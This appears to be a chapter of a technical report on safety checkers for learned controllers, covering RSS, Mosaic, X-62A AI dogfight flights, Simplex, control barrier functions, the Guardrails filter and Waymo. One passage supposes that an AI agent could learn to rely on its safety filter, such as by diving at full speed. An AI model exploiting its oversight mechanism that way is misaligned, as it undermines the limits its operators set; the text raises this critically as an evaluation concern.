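SafetyNet's collision check depends on a forecast, and a path that passes the check may still leave the car with no safe option a second later. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, had already proposed a way to prove that this can't happen. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), replaces the forecast with limits on how badly other drivers may behave. It is their mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others but need not guard against everything imaginable.

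For a car following another, RSS calls the gap safe if the cars would not touch in the following worst case. The front car brakes as hard as a\_max,brake. The rear car accelerates at a\_accel throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at only a\_min,brake until it stops. With v\_r and v\_f as the speeds of the rear and front cars, the minimum gap is:

d\_min = v\_r ρ + ½ a\_accel ρ² + (v\_r + ρ a\_accel)² / (2 a\_min,brake) − v\_f² / (2 a\_max,brake)

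If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and can be relied on to brake at 4 m/s². The front car may brake at 8 m/s².

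1. During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second.
2. It then needs 21.5² ÷ 8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres.
4. The minimum gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres, or a little over two seconds of driving.

Most of the gap comes from assuming that the rear car might brake only half as hard as the front one. If the rear car were also sure to brake at 8 m/s², 14 metres would be enough.

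Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the minimum. The rear car must then make a *proper response*, which means braking at a\_min,brake or harder once the response time is over. A proof by induction shows that this prevents rear-end collisions. The gap must fall below the minimum before a collision can happen, and at that moment, by definition, the proper response still leaves the rear car enough room to stop. Once the gap is safe again, or the rear car has stopped and waits for a safe gap before setting off, the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment. The proof therefore covers a whole drive, whereas Reluplex checked properties of the drone networks one output at a time.

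RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, the safe distance between them is the sum of their stopping distances. If the self-driving car pulls out to pass the van while it and the oncoming car are both doing 40 km/h, they need about 52 metres between them, assuming each has the response time and acceleration above and brakes at 4 m/s². A car can calculate its acceleration limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one, which keeps the calculation fast. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gave formal safety theorems for the same-direction and oncoming rules, treating the two situations separately.

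### What the RSS proof leaves out

The proof holds only while other drivers stay within the assumed limits. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 48 metres, 5 more than it has. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs 68 metres. Assuming that the front car can stop instantly would cover these cases, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it would make normal traffic impossible, because the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the limits.

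The distances and speeds in the formula must also be right. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, notes that errors in measuring positions or recognising objects can make the model's safety conditions wrong, and that neural networks are a big source of such errors. If the car estimates a 38-metre gap as 44 metres, the formula will classify the gap as safe when the car should be braking.

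People whom the sensors can't detect, such as a child about to step out from behind the van, are a harder case. RSS's developers consider it too defensive to assume that somebody could emerge from behind every obstacle, so RSS sets conditions under which the car would not be responsible for hitting such a person. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) objects that the developers disclose neither the assumptions behind these conditions nor how they judged the remaining risk. It also argues that RSS is mainly meant to exclude responsibility, and that this is different from showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

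Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it, so they aim for a car that never causes an accident. They also require it to avoid accidents that others cause, if it can do so without causing another. But a regulator who wants fewer injuries will also care about crashes in which the car did nothing wrong.

### Mosaic: one verifier for two planners

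SafetyNet's results don't separate the benefit of rejecting bad paths from the benefit of having good ones to replace them. Mosaic, the hybrid of PDM-Closed and a partly learned planner called FlowDrive\*, gives some evidence on this. Both planners originally had PDM-Closed's check for collisions within two seconds, which triggered braking at 4.05 m/s² but worked only below 5 m/s.

Le Large and colleagues replaced both checks with a single verifier. It rejects any path that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds, at any speed, assuming other road users keep their current speed and direction. A scoring formula then chooses between the remaining paths, with weights for time to a possible collision, progress and comfort. If neither path passes, the car brakes at 8 m/s² in a straight line.

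The team ran several combinations on the 1,118 scenarios of Val14 in reactive traffic.

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 35 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive\* with its original check | 25 | 32 | 93.0 |
| PDM-Closed with the new verifier | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive\* with the new verifier | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
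| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| Both planners with the new verifier (Mosaic) | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

Each original planner had 25 at-fault collisions, and Mosaic had 16. Checking accounts for the whole reduction, since FlowDrive\* had 15 with the new verifier and no second planner to choose from. Le Large and colleagues regard the differences between 15, 16 and 17 as noise. The new verifier was introduced together with a brake twice as strong, so the experiment doesn't show which change to the check helped.

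Choosing between planners also raised the overall score, reduced the number of scenarios scoring zero from 23 for the better single planner to 17, and made emergency stops rare. PDM-Closed's path failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive\*'s in 0.37%, but both failed together in only 0.12%, so when one path failed, the car could usually follow the other.

Choosing between the two planners' paths helped more on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios, where Mosaic scored 54.1. With the same verifier, FlowDrive\* alone scored 44.1 and PDM-Closed alone scored 42.7. In ten scenarios where crashed cars blocked the way, each planner scored zero by itself, while Mosaic scored 29.8. Choosing helped little in ten construction zones, where both planners proposed bad paths and all three systems scored about 18.

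Le Large and colleagues examined Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions and judged that ten were unavoidable for any planner, mostly because the scenario began too late or the recording contained objects that weren't there. In two more, they found that the benchmark had assigned fault to the wrong driver. They attributed the other four to the crude forecast and to errors in the recorded detections. If the same twelve collisions also occurred with the original planners, the verifier reduced the other collisions from 13 to 4. That reduction is proportionally larger than in the totals, but it depends on the developers' judgement of their own system.

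Similar designs are now reaching commercial products. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry summit, describes an NVIDIA design in which a software layer chooses between paths from a conventional planner and paths from a learned model that reasons about the scene.

### The argument for proposing and checking

SafetyNet, RSS and Mosaic all lend support to the same argument for using learned planners that nobody can verify:

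1. It is easier to judge a path than to find a good one, so a checker can be simple enough to verify.
2. The checker rejects every dangerous path.
3. A safe replacement is available whenever it does.
4. It rejects few enough paths that the learned planner still does most of the driving.
5. Engineers therefore need to verify only the checker, and the car keeps the benefit of the network's skill.

Aircraft engineers reason in much the same way when they use the Simplex architecture or control barrier functions. The Simplex architecture switches to a simpler controller when the complex one fails a test. Control barrier functions adjust a command just enough to keep the machine within safe limits.

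The argument is attractive because showing safety through driving alone would take so long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want driverless cars to cause at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate they cite. Showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software, including each time they retrained a learned planner. A proof about the checker would remain valid after these changes.

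But the checker usually depends on the same perception as the planner. If the car's software misses the cyclist, the network may plan a path through the cyclist, and the checker will find nothing in the way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing systems for every object, and calculate that engineers could then validate perception with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. This works only if the systems rarely fail together, and thick fog can impair both cameras and lidar.

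The forecasts are another weak point. Like PDM-Closed, Mosaic's verifier assumes that nobody turns, so it could approve an overtake just before the cyclist moves out to pass the van. A better forecast would probably need a model trained on how cyclists behave, but then the part of the system that engineers were supposed to verify would contain a neural network. RSS avoids this problem by assuming the worst case within fixed limits, which requires the large gaps in the example above.

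There isn't always a safe replacement, either. Mosaic's emergency stop is the only manoeuvre that doesn't have to pass the verifier. From 20 metres per second, braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres, and on a bend with a radius of 150 metres, a car that brakes in a straight line drifts about two metres from the curve of its lane. A human driver following at the same speed, with equally good brakes and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, needs a 30-metre gap to avoid hitting it. Such a crash would normally be the following driver's fault, so it wouldn't appear among Mosaic's at-fault collisions. Braking halfway through an overtake can also leave the car stopped in the oncoming lane. In SafetyNet's simulations, uncomfortable braking fell by 92% with the checks on, so checking doesn't have to make a car brake harshly, but that average is weak evidence about the rare cases where stopping is the wrong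 thing to do.

A checker can also enforce only the rules written into it. SafetyNet tests for red lights, stop signs and right of way. Mosaic's verifier tests only for collisions, while driving off the road or against the traffic is penalised in the formula used to choose between paths. Neither tests for obstructing other people. A car that waits behind the parked van for ten minutes breaks none of SafetyNet's rules, and the increase in passiveness suggests that the checks make this kind of behaviour more common.

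Engineers can fix many of these gaps by making the checker stricter, but then it rejects more of the planner's paths and the car follows the checker's replacements more often. SafetyNet's rules were in control 7.9% of the time, which probably included many of the most difficult moments. In simulation, planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving were unstable on their own, but with the checks on they had almost no collisions. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that the checks let developers put even immature planners on the road safely. The same result suggests that the car's safety depended mostly on the hand-written rules. Engineers would have to keep adding to those rules for new streets and situations, as they did before the learned planner.

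## AI agents and run-time assurance on the X-62A fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. In 2023, AI agents flew it in practice dogfights while a human pilot sat ready to take over. In 2024, a human pilot flew it and tried to exceed its safety limits while software checked the commands and adjusted dangerous ones. SafetyNet used a learned planner and an automatic check together on a car, whereas these two campaigns tested similar components separately. Unlike a car, an aircraft can't stop and wait, so its backup has to be something it can keep doing, such as flying level.

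### The AlphaDogfight agents

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in a dogfight. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) recounts an early competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020 when the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023), Pope, Ide and colleagues describe the runner-up, which they built at Lockheed Martin. That agent won all five of its fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

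The simulator modelled the F-16's flight in detail and took commands for the throttle and control surfaces 50 times a second. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, and did more damage at closer range. A fight lasted up to 300 seconds. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or went below 1,000 feet.

Lockheed's agent had two levels. At the lower level were three policies, each trained separately by reinforcement learning with its own rewards:

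- One manoeuvred into the area behind the opponent's tail, where the opponent could do little to shake it off.
- One went for close shots that did the most damage, even if they left it open to a counterattack.
- One tried to keep any position from which it could score, even slowly, and was quicker to evade.

A fourth network chose ten times a second which of three lower-level policies flew the aircraft. Each of those policies took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week. They trained against thirty different opponents as well as themselves.

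The competition's score alone would have been a poor training signal, because an untrained agent hardly ever points its nose at an opponent and so would almost never have earned a reward. The team therefore added rewards, designed with advice from fighter pilots, for pointing at the opponent and closing in from behind. It also added a penalty for flying too low, which was close to zero above 1,400 feet, 2 points per step at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,200.

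A penalty like this discourages flying low but doesn't prevent it. Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of the agent in 100 fights against each of three other agents they had trained. Their results add up to 116 fights out of 3,900, or 3%, that ended because one of the aircraft went below 1,000 feet. The version they entered in the final never went that low in its 300 fights, but an agent that did so in 1% of fights would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 without doing it.

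Unlike any pilot, the agent also received the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health from the simulator, without sensor noise. Even with this information, some of its wins became losses when the team ran the same network on a different type of graphics processor. The network's outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently, and the difference grew over thousands of steps. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places, and left the move to real aircraft for later.

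### From simulated to crewed opponents

ACE had planned to fly the agents on small aircraft first, but skipped that phase and went straight to the X-62A, saving a year or more. In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew their own agents on it.

The X-62A suits this kind of test because engineers built it to imitate other aircraft, so it can accept an experimental controller and then disconnect it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the X-62A's computer confines experiments to part of the F-16's normal flight envelope. If the aircraft leaves that part, automatic *safety trips* disconnect the experimental controller and restore the ordinary F-16 controls. A safety pilot on board can also disconnect it at any time.

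At first the opponents and weapons were simulated, so a badly judged attack couldn't cause a collision. DARPA reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it didn't specify. Wind, control delays and errors in measuring the aircraft's own motion are plausible causes, and the rounding problem shows that very small differences can change the course of a fight.

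In 2023, the agents flew against crewed F-16s, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. They began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds.

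The order of the tests therefore mattered. A safety pilot has plenty of time to disconnect an agent that gradually loses height, but may not be able to react in time if the agent suddenly turns into an oncoming aircraft at 2,000 feet. Starting with defensive flying gave the team a chance to find sudden faults while the aircraft were further apart.

Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

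### How much the flights show about safety

The dogfights showed that learned agents can fly a full-sized fighter close to another aircraft, under supervision, without a crash. Kohler describes them as the first use of machine learning in flight-critical systems. They are much weaker evidence of how often such an agent would fail, because an agent that needed rescuing on one flight in ten would still have an 11% chance of completing 21 flights without help.

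Even that calculation is too favorable, because the statement about the safety pilots applies only to the dogfights. Kohler doesn't say how many of the 21 flights included one, whether the pilots took over on the others, or whether the automatic trips activated. The software also changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the early flights tested different software from the late ones, a problem that also arises when a driving planner is retrained.

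The announcements also leave out the winners of the dogfights, the training methods for the agents that flew, the distribution of distances between aircraft and any list of faults. Some of this is presumably secret for military reasons. Without it, outsiders can't compare the agents with human pilots or with a rule-based system, the way researchers have done for driving planners on nuPlan.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Kohler that dogfighting was a problem to solve so that testing of autonomous AI in the air could begin. On that view, the main result is a method for flying an untrusted agent, and the outcome of any one fight matters less.

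### Live sensors and ordinary F-16s

In a July 2026 interview with Aerospace America, Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the DARPA programme manager, said the X-62A agents had "perfect" information in their early flights and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. Crewed F-16s took part in 2023, so he presumably meant that the agents received their opponents' positions from a source other than their own sensors. The dogfights therefore tested planning almost separately from perception, much as nuPlan does for cars.

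Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that in tests in April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor pod to steer the X-62A to intercept a target in the air. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38 jet trainer, according to Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. These accounts don't include the number of failed attempts or how close the aircraft came. An intercept is also simpler than a dogfight.

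DARPA and the Air Force's VENOM programme has also modified a handful of standard F-16s so that AI can fly them. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) reports that these aircraft began flying in June 2026 and that an agent first controlled one in July. On that flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land. According to DARPA (2026), the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a switch lets the pilot move between human and AI control.

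The VENOM aircraft will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which aims at combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Agents will use the same sensors as ordinary F-16s, with the same gaps in what they can detect. Valpiani described a sequence like a new pilot's training, starting with dogfighting and moving to one-against-one fights at longer range, then two against two and four against four. Human pilots may need one or two years to become proficient at four against four. DARPA acknowledges that "many hard questions remain" about how well such agents perform and whether people can trust them. It has not disclosed which companies built the agents.

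Interest in the X-62A is also growing. The Air Force had planned to choose three research projects for the aircraft's flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

All of these aircraft have carried a pilot who can disconnect the agent. DARPA's *AIR* page describes a later transfer to an uncrewed combat aircraft. Remote operators might be able to disconnect the agent there, but only if their radio link works and they have enough time, so the aircraft would need a safeguard that runs on its own computers.

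### Simplex: an untrusted controller with a trusted backup

*Run-time assurance* gives much of the safety pilot's job to software. Its classic form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s and has three parts:

- an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, which normally flies the aircraft;
- a trusted backup controller, which can do much less but is simple enough to verify;
- a monitor, which checks the aircraft's situation many times a second and switches to the backup when necessary.

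The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover the aircraft, and preferably not long before that, which makes the timing hard to get right. An aircraft diving towards a minimum altitude needs room to pull out, so a monitor that switches only at the minimum switches too late. If it switches much too early, the backup flies most of the time and the better controller is of little use.

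Fighter pilots already fly with a system of this kind. Automatic ground collision avoidance predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with the terrain and, if a collision is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It helps pilots who have lost consciousness or become disoriented, and it works regardless of why the aircraft is heading for the ground, which is the property engineers want when a neural network is flying.

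Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three types of run-time assurance. A *switching* system gives control to the backup and returns it once the danger has passed. A *latched* system keeps the backup in control until the aircraft meets some further condition, which prevents rapid switching but interrupts the mission for longer. A *filtering* system makes small changes to the controller's commands to keep the aircraft within its limits.

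### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which turns a safety limit into a rule about how fast an aircraft may approach it. The designer writes a function h of the aircraft's state that is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a minimum altitude, h can simply be the height above the minimum. The filter then requires:

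dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. Suppose α(h) is 0.1 × h per second. An aircraft 1,000 feet above the minimum may then descend at up to 100 feet per second, and an aircraft 100 feet above it at up to 10 feet per second. At the minimum the aircraft may not descend, so it can never go below it.

At each moment the filter looks for the command u that is closest to the desired command u\_des and still obeys the rule:

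minimise ‖u − u\_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

If the desired command is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. SafetyNet chose its replacement paths in a similar way.

An aircraft's controls change its height only indirectly, which makes a barrier function harder to design. Pulling the stick changes the lift on the wings, which gradually changes the direction of flight and, in turn, the height. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of building a barrier function that accounts for these steps. The resulting filter is meant to keep an aircraft away from other aircraft and behind a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that it must not cross. The paper tests the filter in simulation, on both a simple model of an aircraft's motion and a more realistic one. It also cites earlier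 work in which run-time assurance supervised a neural network that taxied an aircraft.

The proof by Molnar and colleagues assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command the filter calculates, however hard the turn, which is a gap that matters for fighters. Simply capping the command at what the aircraft can do would lose the formal guarantee. They instead tuned the filter so that the commands stayed reasonable in their simulations, and left a proper treatment of these limits for later.

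### How Guardrails finds the last safe moment

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter, called Guardrails, that accounts for what the aircraft can do. Guardrails simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current situation and checks whether the manoeuvre would succeed.

The designer first specifies the limits with a function h, as before. With several limits, h is the smallest of the individual margins. An aircraft can be inside its limits and still be unsafe, for example if it is above its minimum altitude but descending too fast to avoid dropping below it. The designer therefore adds a backup manoeuvre and a set of situations that the aircraft can stay in indefinitely by continuing that manoeuvre. A second function, h\_b, is positive or zero in those situations.

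Guardrails simulates the backup for a fixed time T, starting from the current state x, and calculates:

h\_I(x) = the smaller of (the lowest value of h at any time from 0 to T) and (the value of h\_b at time T)

If h\_I is zero or more, the backup would keep the aircraft within every limit and bring it to a situation it can stay in. The states for which this is true make up the *safe set*. Singletary and colleagues call h\_I implicit because nobody writes a formula for the safe set or stores a map of it. The aircraft's computer only has to check whether the aircraft's present state is in the set.

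The last step is to mix the desired command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β · max(0, h\_I))

The weight λ is close to 0 far from the edge of the safe set and rises to 1 at the edge. The constant β sets how abruptly it rises. The aircraft provably never leaves the safe set, because it would have to cross the edge, where λ is 1 and the aircraft follows only the backup command, which keeps it inside. RSS's proof for cars is similar, with braking as the backup.

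### A worked example with an altitude floor

The flight tests used a minimum altitude, or floor, of 18,700 feet. Suppose an aircraft is descending towards it at 200 feet per second, and the backup keeps the wings level and pulls up at 2 g. This is simpler than the real backup. One g balances gravity, and the other slows the descent by about 32 feet per second every second.

1. The aircraft needs 200 ÷ 32 = 6.25 seconds to stop descending. In that time it loses 200² ÷ (2 × 32) = 625 feet.
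2. From 20,000 feet, the pull-up would bottom out at 19,375 feet, so h\_I is 675 feet.
3. From 19,325 feet, it would bottom out exactly at the floor, so h\_I is zero. This is the last safe moment, although the aircraft is still 625 feet above the floor.
4. From 19,200 feet, it would bottom out at 18,575 feet, so h\_I is −125 feet. An alarm that checked only the current altitude would still report 500 feet to spare.

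Now suppose that the agent keeps asking for 0.8 g, which makes the descent steeper, and that β is 0.005 per foot. At a descent of 200 feet per second, the filter would send these commands:

| Altitude (feet) | h\_I (feet) | λ | Command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 675 | 0.03 | 0.84 g |
| 19,625 | 300 | 0.22 | 1.07 g |
| 19,425 | 100 | 0.61 | 1.53 g |
| 19,325 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 g |

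Any command above 1 g slows the descent, and a slower descent takes less room to stop. At 100 feet per second, the pull-up needs only 156 feet. The aircraft therefore doesn't have to reach the conditions in the last row. If the agent keeps pushing down, the two commands balance at 1 g when h\_I is about 360 feet, so the lowest the aircraft can fly level is roughly that height above the floor. A β four times as large would reduce that height to about 90 feet but make the intervention more sudden.

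The answer depends on how accurately the simulation matches the real aircraft. If the aircraft took half a second to respond, it would lose another 100 feet before starting its pull-up, and the row with a margin of 100 feet would be the last safe moment. Guardrails' model does include such a lag.

The backup in the flight tests was a level 180-degree turn, which can take the aircraft away from a geofence without changing its altitude. A level turn at bank angle φ and speed V needs a load of 1/cos φ, in g, and has a radius of V²/(g tan φ). At 700 feet per second, a 60-degree bank needs 2 g and gives a radius of about 8,800 feet, while a 75-degree bank needs 3.9 g and gives about 4,100 feet. An aircraft heading straight for the fence gets one radius closer before it flies parallel to it, so a strict load limit forces the filter to start the turn earlier.

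### The flight tests of September 2024

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot, not an AI agent, supplied the commands and was told to attack the limits. The team reports that Guardrails passed all 14 test points.

In the load test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick, commanding far more than the permitted 4 g. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed between the two limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to it, and for about 25 seconds the pilot tried unsuccessfully to roll back towards the forbidden side. Later tests combined the limits. In the longest, the pilot repeatedly tried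 to break them over ten minutes.

Despite the perfect score, the load on the aircraft exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the filter limited the command and the aircraft's real response is more complicated than the model's. Singletary and colleagues suggest a more detailed model or a lower cap on the command, either of which should be easy to add.

Other results show the drawbacks of the filter's smoothness. Guardrails began to intervene well above the floor, as in the worked example. When the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bounced gently as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more weight would reduce the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

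The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. None of the limits covered speed, and the model did not include changes in speed, so the filter could enforce every limit while the aircraft slowed down. An aircraft that flies too slowly can stall, and may then be unable to make the backup turn. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air.

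The mathematics behind Guardrails requires little of the source of the commands, so there is no theoretical reason why it couldn't supervise an AI agent. But an agent could challenge Guardrails in ways that a pilot pushing the stick towards a boundary does not. It can change its commands 50 times a second, and it may find combinations of speed and attitude that no test pilot tried. The backup turn also assumes that the aircraft is less than 90 degrees from upright. Aircraft in a dogfight often roll further than that, so the turn would have to start differently before Guardrails could cover a whole fight.

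An agent might also fly worse with the filter on. If it trained without one, it has never flown an aircraft that carries out only 40% of its command. Training with the filter would avoid this, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that run-time assurance can also keep an agent safe while it explores. But the agent might then learn to rely on the filter, for example by diving at full speed because the filter always pulls it out. A test with the filter switched off would show whether this had happened.

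### A hazard analysis of a filtered neural network

Before anyone built such a combination of learned controller and run-time assurance, Hobbs and colleagues looked for ways it could fail. They planned a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter based on barrier functions prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside a geofence.

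They used *systems-theoretic process analysis*, a method that treats an accident as a failure of control and not only as the failure of a part. Every component can work as designed and the system can still crash, because the components interact badly or somebody designed the wrong behaviour. The analysis runs roughly as follows:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injury or damage to an aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them.
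2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. In Have Leash, this includes the ground station, the lead pilot, the network, the filter and the safety pilot.
3. For every command in the diagram, they ask when it would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it in the wrong situation, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
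4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about and write requirements to prevent it.

The method is useful here because it treats the filter as a possible cause of accidents. Suppose the filter orders a climb to keep the wingman above its minimum altitude. The climb is unsafe if the lead aircraft is directly above. It is also unsafe if it starts too late, or ends before the wingman is level and the network dives again. A proof that the filter enforces the altitude limit would cover both timing errors but not the collision risk, unless the proof also includes collision avoidance.

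Have Leash has four layers of protection, counting the network's training, which discourages undesirable behaviour. The others are the filter, the aircraft's safety trips and the safety pilot. The layers are not fully independent. If the data on the lead aircraft's position is wrong by 300 feet, the network may fly too close and the filter may allow it. The safety trips may not react either, because they protect the aircraft's flight envelope. The pilot, who can see the other aircraft, is then the only remaining protection. Hobbs and colleagues therefore look for common causes of failure as well as individual faults.

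They also made the test as easy as possible. It would take place in daylight and good weather, away from other traffic, within a fixed band of altitudes. The lead aircraft would at first be simulated, and would fly a planned manoeuvre with only small deviations. These restrictions define a narrow operational design domain. They are sensible for a first test, but little of an analysis that relies on them applies to combat, where the opponent tries to be unpredictable.

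### What a safety filter cannot judge

If its assumptions hold, a filter like Guardrails gives a stronger guarantee than testing can. It covers every command the agent might send, including ones nobody anticipated, and it remains valid when developers retrain the agent. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody can verify a neural network, for limits that can be stated as numbers, such as geofences, altitude and load. The altitude penalty in the AlphaDogfight rewards made low flying rare, but a filter could have prevented it entirely in the same simulator.

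Singletary and colleagues go further, writing that such a filter allows new algorithms to be tested and deployed "without additional safety risks". This claim is too strong, because the filter removes only the risks its designers accounted for. The 2024 tests didn't cover collision with another aircraft, the most obvious danger in a dogfight. The team suggests adding the distance to the other aircraft to the filter's checks, with an evasive manoeuvre as the backup.

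Preventing a collision with the opponent would be much harder than enforcing an altitude floor, because the opponent moves. The filter's simulation of the evasive manoeuvre depends on an assumption about what the opponent will do in the next few seconds. If the assumption is a steady course, a sudden turn can make the result wrong. If it is the worst turn a fighter can make, the filter may keep the aircraft too far apart to dogfight. Cleaveland and colleagues' game-based proofs for ACAS X suggest one way to choose an assumption between these two.

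A filter based on h\_I also doesn't check whether a manoeuvre serves the mission. An agent can intercept the wrong aircraft, abandon its wingman or turn away from a missile while staying inside the geofence, above the altitude floor and below 4 g. SafetyNet's rule-based checks had the same weakness. The consequences can be worse in the air, because a military agent might one day choose what to attack.

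Sometimes a limit is wrong for the situation. If an aircraft can avoid a collision only by pulling 6 g or dipping below the altitude floor for two seconds, a filter set to the limits in these tests will resist that manoeuvre. Designers can rank collision avoidance above the other limits, but then they have to decide in advance which violations are acceptable and when. A human safety pilot can decide on the spot, if there is time.

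The Air Force has started to put agents and automatic limits on the same aircraft. In April 2026, alongside the infrared intercepts, the Test Pilot School integrated an outside developer's agent on the X-62A and tested improved safety rules that stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by the user. Kohler doesn't say which method the rules used, how often they were triggered, or whether the agent was flying at the time.

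## Robotaxis: the safety record and the decisions that went wrong

Waymo's robotaxis drive with nobody at the wheel, whereas every flight of the X-62A carried a pilot who could disconnect the software. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to compare most of their crash rates with those of human drivers. The cars have also made a series of bad decisions that broke traffic laws or blocked streets but caused no crash, so the crash rates don't include them.

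### What Waymo has disclosed about its planner

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with three main parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and numerical summaries that other parts of the network can use. The second, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. For example, if a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, this model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. The third, the World Decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

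This model is too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce its behaviour. Waymo also trains the driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, where another learned model, the Critic, helps evaluate the driving. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless cars have produced far more data than people have. The cars therefore have a learned planner, although Waymo doesn't disclose the planner's reward function or how much hand-written code remains around it.

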